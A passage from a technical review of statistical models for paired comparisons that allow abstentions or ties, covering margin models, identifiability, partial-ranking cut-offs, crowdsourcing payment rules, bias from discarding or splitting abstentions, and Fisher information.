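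Hunter also gives a simple algorithm for computing the estimates. It alternates between updating the strengths with θ fixed and updating θ with the strengths fixed, and no round can lower the likelihood. Agresti notes that ordinary statistical software can also fit the logistic and normal versions.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers treats them as independent, but each secretary in the ribbon experiment judged all ten pairs. Agresti explains that the estimates still approach the right values as the data grow, provided the model holds, but the usual standard errors are no longer valid. The college survey has the same problem, since its 340 raters gave about 32 answers each.

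### When the data can't fix the scores or the margin

If nobody abstains, the estimated margin λ is zero, because raising λ makes every choice of an item less probable. If everybody abstains, raising λ always makes the answers more probable, so the estimate grows without limit and the scores remain undetermined.

Between these extremes, the share of abstentions gives a rough idea of the margin. In the logistic model, raters abstain most often when the items are equal, with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). If raters abstain 15% of the time overall, as in the college survey, λ must be at least about 0.3. It must be larger if many pairs are unequal, because raters abstain less often on those pairs.

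Having both votes and abstentions does not always guarantee a finite best margin. Suppose a survey of three colleges has one answer for each pair. A beats B, and the raters abstain between A and C and between B and C. Let the scores be 0.75λ for A, 0 for C and −0.75λ for B. The gap between A and B is 1.5λ, and the other two gaps are 0.75λ, which is within the margin. As λ grows, all three answers become almost certain, so no finite margin is best. The answers fit a single scale so well that they contain no information about the size of the errors.

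The problem goes away if another rater contradicts the earlier answer by naming B over A, because a very large margin would then make at least one of the two votes very improbable. The best fit now gives all three colleges the same score, with λ = ln 3, or about 1.10.

Hunter proves that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each have a single best fit if the data contain at least one tie and meet a condition on wins. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. If one group won every comparison against the other, raising all of its scores would always improve the fit. A single item that lost every comparison is enough to violate the condition. The same condition on wins applies to the Plackett-Luce model, and Hunter had to remove four of 87 drivers when using that model to analyze the 2002 NASCAR season because they finished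 last in every race they entered.

Hunter left open whether the condition on wins is necessary for models with ties. The last example shows that it isn't, because college C has no wins or losses but its two abstentions are enough to place it. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues, 2025) provides a necessary and sufficient condition for three-answer models, which earlier work lacked.

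This problem is usually less likely in large surveys, even when most pairs are never compared. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) shows that, when the error distribution is known in advance, the probability that a particular split of the items into two groups causes the problem shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons across the split grows. The items most at risk are therefore those with few comparisons. In the college survey, each college appeared in about 84 answers on average.

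If the condition fails, the analyst can still rank most of the items. Butler and Whelan give a procedure that finds the outcomes with an estimated probability of exactly 0 or 1, sets them aside and estimates the rest. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a penalty to the likelihood of several models, including Rao-Kupper and Davidson, so that every item gets a finite score. The scores of items that always won or always lost depend partly on the size of the penalty the analyst chooses.

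## How well do these estimators recover partial rankings from real answers?

The fitted scores and margin contain errors, so when a pair's true score gap is close to the true margin, its fitted gap can easily fall on the wrong side of the fitted margin. Xu and colleagues propose two cut-offs that allow for these errors. They test their rankings on simulated answers and three real surveys.

### A cut-off on each side of the margin

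If λ̂ is the fitted margin, the lower cut-off is λ̂ − 3Δ and the upper cut-off is λ̂ + 3Δ. The allowance for error is

Δ = 2 × √ln(n + 1) × SE

where n is the number of items and SE is the largest standard error among the fitted scores and the margin.

The standard errors come from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. When the peak is flatter, a wider range of scores fits the answers almost equally well, so the standard error is larger. With many unknowns, the curvature is a matrix, and inverting it gives the variance of each estimate.

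Comparing a score gap with the margin uses estimates of two scores and the margin. If all three are within Δ of their true values, the comparison is off by at most 3Δ. A pair is then truly within the margin if its fitted gap is at most λ̂ − 3Δ, and truly outside it if its fitted gap is above λ̂ + 3Δ.

In large samples the errors are roughly normal. If the variance estimate is correct, the chance that any one estimate misses by more than Δ is at most 2/(n + 1)². There are n + 1 estimates, so the chance that at least one misses by more than Δ is at most 2/(n + 1). With 20 items this is 2/21, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.90. If the estimated variance is only half the true variance, the formula gives no guarantee. This is a real risk in the college survey because each rater gave many answers, which makes the usual standard errors unreliable.

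Xu and colleagues count each unranked pair as a discovery, so they call the lower cut-off conservative and the upper one aggressive. When the guarantee holds, every pair that the lower cut-off leaves unranked is truly within the margin, so the false discovery rate, the share of unranked pairs that should have been ranked, is zero. The pairs that the upper cut-off leaves unranked include every pair truly within the margin, so its power, the share of those pairs that it finds, is 1.

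According to a remark in the paper, the power result holds because the upper cut-off detects all comparable pairs as comparable. The definitions instead imply that every pair it ranks is truly comparable, though it may leave many other comparable pairs unranked. This "aggressive" cut-off is therefore the safer choice for a reader who wants to trust every "A is above B" in the ranking.

The allowance is also so wide that the guarantee is of little use with data as sparse as the survey's. It comes to 10.5 standard errors for 20 items and 14.2 for 261. In the logistic model, one answer contributes at most 1/3 to the Fisher information about a score, which is the amount an analyst would get from seeing the rater's perceived gap itself. A college with 84 answers, the survey average, therefore has a standard error of at least about 0.19, which makes 3Δ at least 2.6. At a gap of 2.6, the better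 college would win 93% of forced choices, yet the upper cut-off would leave even such pairs unranked. The lower cut-off would be negative for any fitted margin below 2.6, so it would leave no pair unranked.

*Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) controls a different error by tying neighbouring items when the probability that their order is right falls below a chosen threshold. An item that could join either neighbour should join the one where the order is less certain. As in the α-cut, these ties reflect uncertainty about the order, so they should disappear as evidence accumulates. In the margin model, pairs within the margin stay unranked even as more data shrink Δ and bring both cut-offs closer to λ.

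### Simulated raters

Xu and colleagues simulated data by drawing scores for 20 items from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, then generating 10,000 answers from the logistic model with a margin. They repeated both steps 20 times.

The results are F1 scores. For each kind of outcome, such as "unranked", precision is the share of predicted cases that are right, recall is the share of true cases that the method finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the kinds of outcome, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the cases before computing F1.

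With a margin of 1, the average Macro-F1 was 0.979 for the logistic model, 0.968 for the normal model and 0.845 for the uniform model. The logistic model's Macro-F1 stayed between 0.975 and 0.982 as the margin varied from 0.5 to 2. The uniform model's weaker result is unsurprising because its abstentions carry no direct information about the scores.

This was an easy test, because the logistic model generated the answers and the scores were far apart. Half of the pairs differ in score by more than about 9.5, and at that gap simulated raters name the better item more than 99.9% of the time. Only 11 of the 190 pairs (about 6%) have scores within 1 of each other.

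Xu and colleagues also checked the cut-offs for margins from 0.25 to 2. The false discovery rate was always zero at the lower cut-off, and the power was always 1 at the upper one. But with 1,000 answers per item, 3Δ is at least about 0.54. The lower cut-off should therefore be negative for margins of 0.25 and 0.5, and the false discovery rate is zero there only because the method leaves no pairs unranked.

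### Correctness and completeness

For real surveys, Xu and colleagues use two measures, both computed only on pairs that the true order ranks. Completeness is the share of those pairs that the method also ranks, in either direction. Correctness is the share of the pairs ranked by both that the method puts in the right order. If the true order ranks ten pairs and the method ranks eight of them, seven correctly, completeness is 8/10 and correctness is 7/8.

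A more cautious method usually gains correctness and loses completeness, so Xu and colleagues combine the two in their geometric mean. In the example the product of the two is 7/10, the share of all ten pairs that the method gets right. The product always equals this share, because the number of pairs ranked by both the method and the true order cancels out. The geometric mean therefore penalises an unranked pair as much as a wrong one, and guessing at random on the pairs a method left out could raise its score but never lower it. None of the three measures penalises ranking a pair that the true order leaves unranked, so they are strange measures for a method meant to identify when not to rank.

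Real surveys rarely come with a true order, so Xu and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of the answers, treated the other 20% as the truth, and repeated this for 20 random splits. But the held-out answers also contain errors. If two items are equal and the margin is 1, raters still choose one of them 54% of the time. The true partial ranking leaves this pair unranked and loses completeness for each of those votes, so even a perfect method would not get the maximum score.

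### Images, ages and colleges

In the image survey, 342 raters gave 52,043 answers about which of two images had better quality. The 240 images were 15 originals and 15 distorted versions of each. Xu and colleagues report detailed results for one original and its versions, and say the results for the others were similar. In the age survey, 91 volunteers gave 9,589 answers about which of two people looked older, using 25 photographs. Raters could abstain in both surveys, as in the college survey.

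Xu and colleagues compared the margin models with eight versions of the α-cut, which got their probabilities from different ranking algorithms. The table shows the logistic model with a margin and, for each survey, the α-cut with the best geometric mean. Each figure is a median over the 20 splits, so the last column is not exactly the geometric mean of the two before it.

| Survey | Method | Correctness | Completeness | Geometric mean |
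|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Logistic with margin | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| Images | Best α-cut | 0.914 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Ages | Logistic with margin | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.883 |
| Ages | Best α-cut | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.862 |
| Colleges | Logistic with margin | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Colleges | Best α-cut | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.745 |

On images and ages, the margin model ranked more pairs with about the same correctness. On colleges, its lead of 0.013 was smaller than the α-cut's standard deviation of 0.030 across the splits.

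The gain in completeness is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues report no values of α for the α-cuts, though they describe how they tuned the underlying ranking algorithms. A lower α would have ranked more pairs, probably with more mistakes. Comparing the methods' correctness at equal completeness would show which one orders pairs better.

The college results show how much the geometric mean rewards ranking every pair. The margin model got about 58% of the held-out preferences right and left about 24% unranked. Tossing a coin for the unranked ones would have raised the share right to about 70% and the geometric mean to 0.84, higher than either method achieved. Four of the α-cut versions ranked every pair with a correctness of about 0.51, hardly better than chance, and still had a geometric mean of 0.71. Xu and colleagues dismiss these four results as unreasonable.

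They also compared some of their rankings with outside information. In the image survey, three distorted images were ranked on the same level, and their average quality ratings in the original database were 50.96, 50.29 and 48.62. The similar ratings are encouraging, but this is a single example picked after the fact.

The true ages of the people in the photographs were known. The fitted ranking had seven levels, with a 46-year-old man alone at the top, above a 51-year-old woman. Xu and colleagues attribute his position to his wrinkles and white hair, and explain three other conflicts with the true ages in a similar way. If most raters share a wrong impression, more answers will only strengthen the statistical support for the wrong order. The survey measures how old people look, so held-out answers from the same raters can't show whether the ranking matches their true ages.

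In the college ranking, Yale, Princeton and Harvard came first, followed by a group that included MIT and Stanford. Peking University was on the third level with Oxford and Cambridge. Xu and colleagues attributed its high rank to the raters, most of whom were in China. A different mix of raters could have ranked the same colleges differently.

### A separate margin for each rater

*iSplit LBI* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives each rater her own scores and margin, each equal to a common value plus a personal deviation. In the college survey, these deviations add 340 × 262 = 89,080 unknowns, eight times the number of answers, so the data can't determine them without further assumptions.

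They assume that most raters share roughly the same ranking. To build this in, they add a penalty to the negative log-likelihood, equal to a constant times the sum over raters of

√(sum of the squares of the rater's deviations)

This penalty grows in proportion to the deviations, so even very small ones add to it. A rater's deviations stay at exactly zero unless they improve the fit faster than the penalty grows. Since the square root covers all of a rater's deviations, they become non-zero together, and the method selects whole raters instead of individual scores.

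Many raters may differ slightly from the common ranking, but not by enough to overcome this penalty. The method therefore splits each rater's deviations into a strong part, which has the penalty above, and a weak part, which has a squared penalty that is tiny for small deviations. It uses both parts to predict a rater's answers, but flags her as unusual only if her strong part is not zero. The algorithm starts with every rater at the common ranking and lets them depart from it step by step, the most unusual first. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data kept out of the fit, determines when to stop.

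Xu and colleagues first tried the method on 50 simulated raters, each with a 20% chance of having her own preferences. It flagged 13 raters, which they describe as perfect detection. A flag is harder to interpret with real raters, because someone with unusual taste may look the same as someone who clicks carelessly or tries to manipulate the result. They also show that raters flagged early are further from the common scores than raters flagged late. This is weak confirmation, because the method selects raters by how far their answers pull them from the common fit.

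Each held-out answer is a vote for one item, a vote for the other or an abstention, so Micro-F1 is the share of answers that the model predicts correctly. On ages, it rose from 0.741 for the 2018 logistic model to 0.779 for the individual model. On colleges, it rose from 0.552 to 0.649, and Macro-F1 rose from 0.513 to 0.645. Predictions of votes improved only slightly, so most of the gain on colleges came from predicting abstentions better.

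For comparison, a complete ranking that predicted 70% of the college votes correctly and never predicted an abstention would score about 0.60, because abstentions make up only 15% of the answers. By this rough standard, the individual model helped predict answers, but the shared margin did not.

The α-cut's results are harder to trust. Its best Micro-F1 on colleges was 0.354, but the correctness and completeness reported in 2018 imply that it should have predicted at least 47% of all answers. The two papers tuned it over different settings, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

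A model can predict abstentions better without ranking the items accurately for each rater. In their simulation, Xu and colleagues trained the model on 80% of each rater's answers and tested it on the rest. If they did the same with colleges, the model had about 26 answers per rater to learn from. That is far too few to estimate personal scores for 261 colleges, but enough to distinguish raters who always abstain from those who never do. The personal margin could capture this habit whatever its cause, including not having heard of most of the colleges. Refitting the model with common scores and a separate margin for each rater would show how much of the gain comes from the margins.

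### Abstaining out of ignorance

In 2018, Xu and colleagues blamed the weaker college results on abstentions from raters who didn't know a college. Such abstentions do distort the margin model's rankings, because it ranks a pair only if more than half of all answers, abstentions included, would favour the same item. Suppose two colleges have a gap of 4 and the margin is 1, so that raters who know both name the better one 95% of the time. If 60% of raters have never heard of one of them and abstain, only 38% of all answers name the better college. From those answers alone, the model would leave the pair unranked. A larger gap wouldn't change this, since at most 40% of answers could name the better college.

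The errors also affect other pairs. An abstention pulls two scores together, so a little-known college's score moves towards the scores of the colleges that raters happened to see it with. Extra abstentions also raise the margin, which is the same for every pair.

But ignorance is probably not the whole explanation. Correctness, which counts only held-out votes and not abstentions, was 0.763 on colleges and 0.911 on images. Ignorance could lower it indirectly by distorting the scores, but there are two simpler reasons. The college survey had about 0.3 answers per pair, compared with about 32 in the age survey, so the college scores are much less precise. People's tastes in colleges also differ more than their judgements of age or image quality. Xu and colleagues do not report refitting the model without the abstentions that raters attributed to ignorance, which would have tested their explanation.

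An analyst could try to separate the two kinds of abstention by adding to the model a probability that the rater doesn't know one of the items. Lopsided pairs would be the most informative. With a margin of 1, the logistic model predicts that raters abstain only 4% of the time at a gap of 4, so if 40% abstain there, closeness can't be the main reason. However, the estimate depends on how quickly abstentions should fall as the gap grows. They fall more slowly in Davidson's model, which would predict 19% at the same gap.

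Without such assumptions, an analyst can't tell from a single "I can't decide" button why raters abstained. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for ties and incomparability. If 15% of raters abstain on a pair, the answers are equally consistent with 15% ties, 15% incomparability or any mixture of the two. With a separate button for each reason, the analyst can count the clicks. The proof doesn't depend on what the two reasons are, so it also applies to "too close" and "don't know", but it assumes that raters click the button that matches their reason.

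With separate buttons, an analyst who treats each pair on its own needs many answers per pair. Under the error bound that Saravanan and colleagues use, estimating an abstention rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 answers about one pair. The college survey would need a model that combines information from different pairs.

Saravanan and colleagues show that asking raters the same question twice reveals how much they differ in their tendency to abstain. Suppose 20% of answers about a pair are abstentions. If every rater has a 20% chance of abstaining, 4% of raters will abstain both times. If a fifth of the raters always abstain and the others never do, 20% will abstain both times. The result requires that a rater's second answer not depend on her first. A rater who remembers her first answer would violate this condition.

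A rater who is asked about the same pair twice should abstain both times if they have never heard of one of the colleges, but may abstain once and then choose if they know both and find them close. Repeated abstentions would therefore suggest ignorance without proving it, since a rater could also see the two colleges as equal every time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, so their work doesn't show how large these differences are among real raters.

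### Paying people to skip questions

How often raters abstain also depends on what they gain by it. Crowdsourcing workers who earn a fixed amount per answer have an incentive to guess. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule under which a worker benefits from skipping a question exactly when her confidence in her best answer is below a threshold T.

The requester hides a few check questions with known answers among the others. The reward starts small, and each correct answer to a check question multiplies it by 1/T. A skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = 1/2, three check questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. If a worker with confidence p answers, her expected reward is multiplied by p/T, so answering raises it only if p is above T. With two options, her best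 guess is right at least half the time, so skipping can make sense only if T is above 1/2.

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives workers this incentive and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted check answers are all wrong. At a confidence of exactly T, a worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

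A worker who gets one check answer wrong and skips the rest receives the minimum, which can be taken as zero. If she answers one of the skipped questions instead, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Pay can't be negative, so both amounts on the left must also be zero. Repeating this step shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the reward to zero. The equation then implies that a right answer pays 1/T times as much as a skip.

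The rule also pays little to people who click at random. With two options and three check questions, a random clicker earns an eighth of the maximum on average. A rule that adds up separate rewards for each question would pay half the maximum on average.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They ran nine tasks, such as spotting the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, with 35 workers in each of three conditions. In the first, workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount for each check question they got right. In the second, they could skip questions under the new rule. In the third, they could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. When several workers' answers were combined by majority vote, allowing skips also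 gave lower error rates in most cases, often by half or more.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule, because workers on fixed pay couldn't skip questions. Letting them skip, without changing their pay, might have removed many of the errors. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that workers fully understand a new rule after a few tasks for small sums. They don't think moderately different payments would have changed the results much.

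Their rule requires questions with a right answer. It would suit the age survey but not the college survey, since "which college is more attractive" has no correct answer. It also doesn't distinguish workers who know too little about two items from workers who find them close, because both have low confidence.

The rule would also change what the margin means. If a rater perceives a gap x with logistic errors and, before looking, considers all true gaps equally likely, her confidence that the better-looking item is better is σ(|x|). This exceeds T when |x| exceeds ln(T/(1 − T)), which is the margin model with λ = ln(T/(1 − T)), or 1.10 for T = 0.75 and 2.20 for T = 0.9. A requester could therefore double the margin by changing only the payment, with the same items and the same raters' eyesight. A fitted margin reflects how much a mistake costs the rater as well as what she can perceive.

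The form of the question also affects how often machine judges report ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a language model that rated responses one at a time and used only about 20 different scores, so most pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When asked directly which of two responses was better, the model called only 3.9% of pairs a tie. In 3,662 pairs that had tied on the separate ratings but had different reference scores, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time when asked directly, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66% for small differences in reference score to 94% for large ones, so many of the original ties came from the coarse scale and not from the responses. Human raters may react differently, but their abstention rate could also depend on how the question is worded.

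## What is lost when abstentions are discarded, split or forced?

An analyst who doesn't model abstentions usually fits a plain Bradley-Terry model to the votes. If the margin model of Xu and colleagues is true, we can calculate the error of this fit. For example, with logistic errors, a margin of 1, and a score gap of 2 between items A and B, raters name A in 73.1% of answers, abstain in 22.2% and name B in 4.74%.

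### One pair under each treatment

For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is the logarithm of A's votes divided by B's. As answers accumulate, it converges to a value that depends on the treatment:

- Discarding the abstentions leaves 73.1 against 4.74, which gives a gap of ln 15.4, or 2.74.
- Counting each abstention as half a vote for each side gives 84.2 against 15.8, and a gap of 1.67.
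- Under forced choice, raters who would have abstained may flip a coin. On average this gives the same shares as half-votes, so the gap is again 1.67.
- They may instead name the item that looks better to them, however slightly. This is the margin model with λ = 0. A gets 88.1% of the votes and the estimated gap is 2, which is correct.

Each treatment implies a different split among the abstaining raters. In the margin model, 68% of them lean towards A, which would gain 15.0 percentage points if they followed their leanings. Discarding them is equivalent to assuming that they would split 94 to 6, like the other raters, and half-votes are equivalent to assuming an even split. The model's 68% lies between 50% and 94%, so discarding overstates the gap and half-votes understate it.

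The table gives the estimates for three true gaps, all with a margin of 1.

| True gap | Abstentions discarded | Half-votes or coin flips | Leanings followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 3.58 | 4 |

If raters abstain on a share a of comparisons between equal items, discarding the abstentions multiplies the estimate of a small gap by about 1 + a, and splitting them into half-votes multiplies it by about 1 − a². With a margin of 1, a is 0.46, and the factors are 1.46 and 0.79. If a is 0.15, they are 1.15 and 0.98, so half-votes do little harm when abstentions are rare.

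Some rating systems give abstentions more weight. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models, treated a draw as one win plus one loss. This gives a draw twice the weight of two half-votes and would shrink the gap of 2 to 1.26.

### The bias formula

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the bias for the coin-flip case. They assume that answers follow the Rao-Kupper model, with θ = e^λ as before, and that raters without a tie option pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. The fitted Bradley-Terry probability must then equal P(i) + ½P(tie). Solving for the fitted gap d̂ gives

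d̂ = d + ln [ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ]

For d = 2 and λ = 1, θ is 2.718. The numerator is 6.57 and the denominator is 9.12, so the bias is ln(6.57/9.12) = −0.33. The fitted gap is therefore 2 − 0.33 = 1.67, as before.

The bias always shrinks the estimated gap, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.43 for λ = 1. As a fraction of the gap, the bias is largest when the gap is small. For λ = 1, it is 21% for very small gaps, 16% at a gap of 2 and 10% at a gap of 4.

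The result depends entirely on the coin-flip assumption. In the Rao-Kupper model, the error that produces ties also gives almost every rater a slight leaning, and if raters follow that leaning, the bias vanishes. Real raters probably follow their leaning sometimes and choose at random other times, which would put the fitted gap between 1.67 and 2.

An analyst who knows λ can correct the bias after fitting by solving the formula for the true gap that gives 1.67. Liu and colleagues instead correct it during training. At each step, their algorithm treats the reward model's current gap as the biased one, solves for the true gap and uses that in the Bradley-Terry loss.

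As printed, this correction increases the bias. The loss is lowest when the gap inside it is 1.67. The reward model's own gap is then the biased version of 1.67, which is 1.38, so the procedure shrinks the true gap of 2 twice. To recover 2, the loss would have to contain the biased version of the model's gap. Liu and colleagues report better test accuracy with the correction, but if their code follows the printed steps, the improvement must have another cause.

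### When the bias changes the ranking

Part of the bias only multiplies every gap by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the items. The rest varies with the size of the gap. Discarding abstentions lowers the ratio between true gaps of 4 and 1 from 4 to about 3.5, while counting them as half-votes raises it to about 4.5.

This distortion can reverse the order of two items that raters have never compared directly. Suppose college W's true score is 4.4 above college Z's, college X's is 2 above college Y's, and Y's is 2 above Z's. W is then 0.4 above X. If raters have compared only these three pairs and the analyst discards abstentions, W's estimated score is 5.37 above Z's. X's is 2.74 + 2.74, or 5.47, above Z's, so X ranks ahead of W. The order reverses because discarding abstentions adds 0.74 to each of the two small gaps, or 1.48 in total, but only 0.97 to the large gap.

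Half-votes cause the opposite error. If W were only 3.8 above Z, it should rank below X, but half-votes would put W 3.39 above Z and X only 3.34 above Z. Direct comparisons between W and X would help correct the order in both cases.

Neither treatment gives the analyst an estimate of the margin, so she would have to choose the cut-off for a partial ranking herself.

### If Davidson's model is true instead

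Since abstentions don't affect the odds between two items in Davidson's model, discarding them leaves the estimated gap at exactly 2. With ν = 1.72, as before, raters name A 56.6% of the time, abstain 35.8% and name B 7.7%. Counting each abstention as half a vote for each item reduces the estimated gap from 2 to 1.07.

Fitting the margin model to these shares would also cause bias, giving a gap of 1.38 and a margin of 1.11.

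Asking raters who abstain which item they would pick if they had to could show which model is closer to the truth. At a gap of 2, the margin model predicts that 68% of these answers favour the better item, compared with 94% of ordinary votes. Davidson's model, combined with the choice axiom behind it, predicts 88% for both groups. If raters who abstain have no leaning, their answers should split evenly.

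### Discarding draws between language models

Tang and colleagues used real votes to test the effect of discarding draws. Their three datasets came from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for search and images, and users declared a draw in roughly 30–40% of the comparisons. They used four rating systems that update two models' ratings after each result. One was Elo, the chess system, in which a draw moves the two ratings closer together. They went through the votes in chronological order, predicting a win, loss or draw from the current ratings and then updating the ratings after each vote.

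Skipping the updates for draws made the predictions slightly better, even though the test still included draws. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for the Bradley-Terry version, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search data, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from having fewer updates.

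These results are stronger evidence against half-votes than against modelling draws. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a built-in draw margin, gained the least, and its overall accuracy on the search data barely changed.

Tang and colleagues also found that draws were hardly related to how close the two models' ratings were. Draws were noticeably less common only in the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating differences, and by just 4–11%. They conclude that draws give more information about the question than about the models, and report that draws were more common on very easy questions.

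However, the weak relation is not strong evidence against a margin, because when gaps are small, the margin model predicts that draws are nearly as common between unequal models as between equal ones. On the main dataset, the rating systems correctly predicted only about 61% of the votes that had a winner, which suggests a typical gap of around 0.45. If users declare a draw 35% of the time between equal models, the margin model predicts draws 33% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 28% at a gap of 1.

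### What one comparison reveals

Bias is only one cost of handling abstentions badly. Throwing away or scrambling answers also makes the estimate less precise, and Fisher information measures this. For one comparison, it is

I(d) = sum over the possible answers of (slope of the answer's probability)² / (the answer's probability)

The slope is how fast an answer's probability changes as the gap d increases. An answer is informative if its slope is steep relative to its probability. With N independent comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(N × I).

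For a gap of 2 and a known margin of 1, the calculation is short. A logistic probability p has the slope p(1 − p), so the chance of naming A rises at a rate of 0.197 and the chance of naming B falls at 0.045. The chance of an abstention must fall at the difference, 0.151. The three answers therefore contribute

- naming A: 0.197² / 0.731 = 0.053
- abstaining: 0.151² / 0.222 = 0.104
- naming B: 0.045² / 0.047 = 0.043

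The total is 0.199 before rounding the parts. Abstentions make up 22% of the answers and provide 52% of the information.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other treatments, assuming that the analyst knows λ and uses the correct formula for the data she has left. There is therefore no bias, and any loss is only in precision.

| Treatment | Information at gap 0 | Information at gap 2 |
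|---|---|---|
| Abstentions modelled | 0.287 | 0.199 |
| Forced choice, leanings followed | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| Forced choice, coin flips | 0.155 | 0.110 |
| Abstentions discarded | 0.287 | 0.066 |

When the gap is 2, modelling the abstentions makes 100 answers as useful as 190 forced choices in which raters follow their leanings, or 300 answers from which the analyst discards the abstentions.

Discarding abstentions loses nothing when the gap between two items is 0, because an abstention does not indicate which item is better. Raters abstain 22.2% of the time whether A is 2 above B or 2 below it. The chance of abstaining peaks when the items are equal, where its slope is zero. Once the votes have shown that A is ahead, abstentions help to estimate the gap, because an abstention is about 11 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 4.

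An "I can't decide" button gives more information than forced choice even at a gap of 0, where 46% of raters use it, because it removes the votes based on the smallest perceived differences and the remaining votes are more reliable. Between equal items, information is greatest when λ = ln 2 (about 0.69), which gives each of the three answers a probability of one third.

At a gap of 2, coin flips give slightly more information than leanings because the number of raters who flip depends on the size of the gap. An analyst who knows λ can recover some of that information from the shares, but a plain Bradley-Terry fit cannot, and it estimates the gap as 1.67.

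Half-votes preserve much more information than coin flips, although both give the same biased estimate of the gap. An analyst who knows λ can use the correct formula to convert the average half-vote score into a gap, with an effective information of 0.188 at a gap of 2, close to the full 0.199. Almost all the harm from half-votes therefore comes from fitting the wrong curve. Coin flips also add random noise that no later correction can remove.

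### When the margin is unknown

If 22% of raters abstain, the items may be close or the margin may be wide. An analyst who has to estimate λ from the same answers needs to separate these two explanations, and this uses up part of the information. With I(λ) for the information about the margin and C for the term that links the two estimates, what remains for the gap is

I(d) − C² / I(λ) = 0.199 − 0.175² / 0.360 = 0.114

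This is only slightly more than the 0.105 from forced choices when raters follow their leanings. At a gap of 0, C is zero by symmetry and the information stays at 0.287.

A survey with many pairs does better because all the pairs share one margin, λ. Once the other pairs provide an accurate estimate of λ, each new comparison contributes nearly the full 0.199. This gain depends on the assumption of a common margin, which fails if raters don't know some of the items.

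The gain also depends on the margin model. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1.72, a comparison with an abstention option gives information of 0.134 at a gap of 0 and 0.101 at a gap of 2. Forced choices that keep the same odds would give 0.250 and 0.105. In that model, raters who abstain are no less reliable than the others, so letting them abstain only removes votes. Discarding the abstentions causes no bias, but at a gap of 2 it reduces the information from 0.101 to 0.067.

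### Choosing questions with an "about equal" answer

The calculations so far take the pairs as given. In active learning, an algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers, and the chance that a rater will abstain affects which question is best.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied this for robots that learn how a person wants them to move. The person sees two possible movements and picks one. Each movement's score is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the robot has to learn the weights.

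An earlier method, volume removal, searches for the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under forced choice, a question that shows the same movement twice scores highest on this measure. In practice, the method tends to produce nearly identical options, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or at 5.1 metres per second.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

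gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is high when the algorithm cannot predict the answer. The second is low when a person would find the question easy, whatever their weights. Two identical movements give a gain of zero because the weights don't affect the probability of each answer.

Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer using a formula identical to the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and one puts the first movement 2 ahead while the other puts it 2 behind. A forced choice then gains 0.47 bits, and a question that allows "about equal" with a margin of 1 gains 0.52. If the movements are equal under one set and 4 apart under the other, the gains are 0.26 and 0.41 bits. The "about equal" answer helps most when the size of the gap is uncertain.

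In simulations of 100 people with random weights on four tasks, including driving a car and moving a robot arm, choosing questions by information gain learned the weights faster than choosing them by volume removal, whether or not people had the option not to choose. That option also reduced the number of wrong choices.

Two versions of the simulation tested whether "about equal" answers help only by preventing mistakes. In one, the algorithm learned from these answers. In the other, it discarded any question answered this way. Learning from the answers gave better results on three tasks and made little difference on the fourth, a simple mathematical system. In a further simulation, each person had a different margin between 0 and 2. Knowing the margin helped, but even when the algorithm had to learn the margin, questions with the "about equal" option gave better results than forced choices.

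In all these simulations, the answers came from the same model the algorithm assumed. The study with real people used only forced choices. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in two of the three tasks they said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. These results support choosing questions by information gain, but give no evidence about how informative real "about equal" answers are.

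Other algorithms treat an abstention mainly as a missing label. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) estimates how often a labeller abstains and uses the estimate when choosing the next example. This suits labellers with gaps in their knowledge, who may abstain even when an example is not a close call.

### Searching for a boundary

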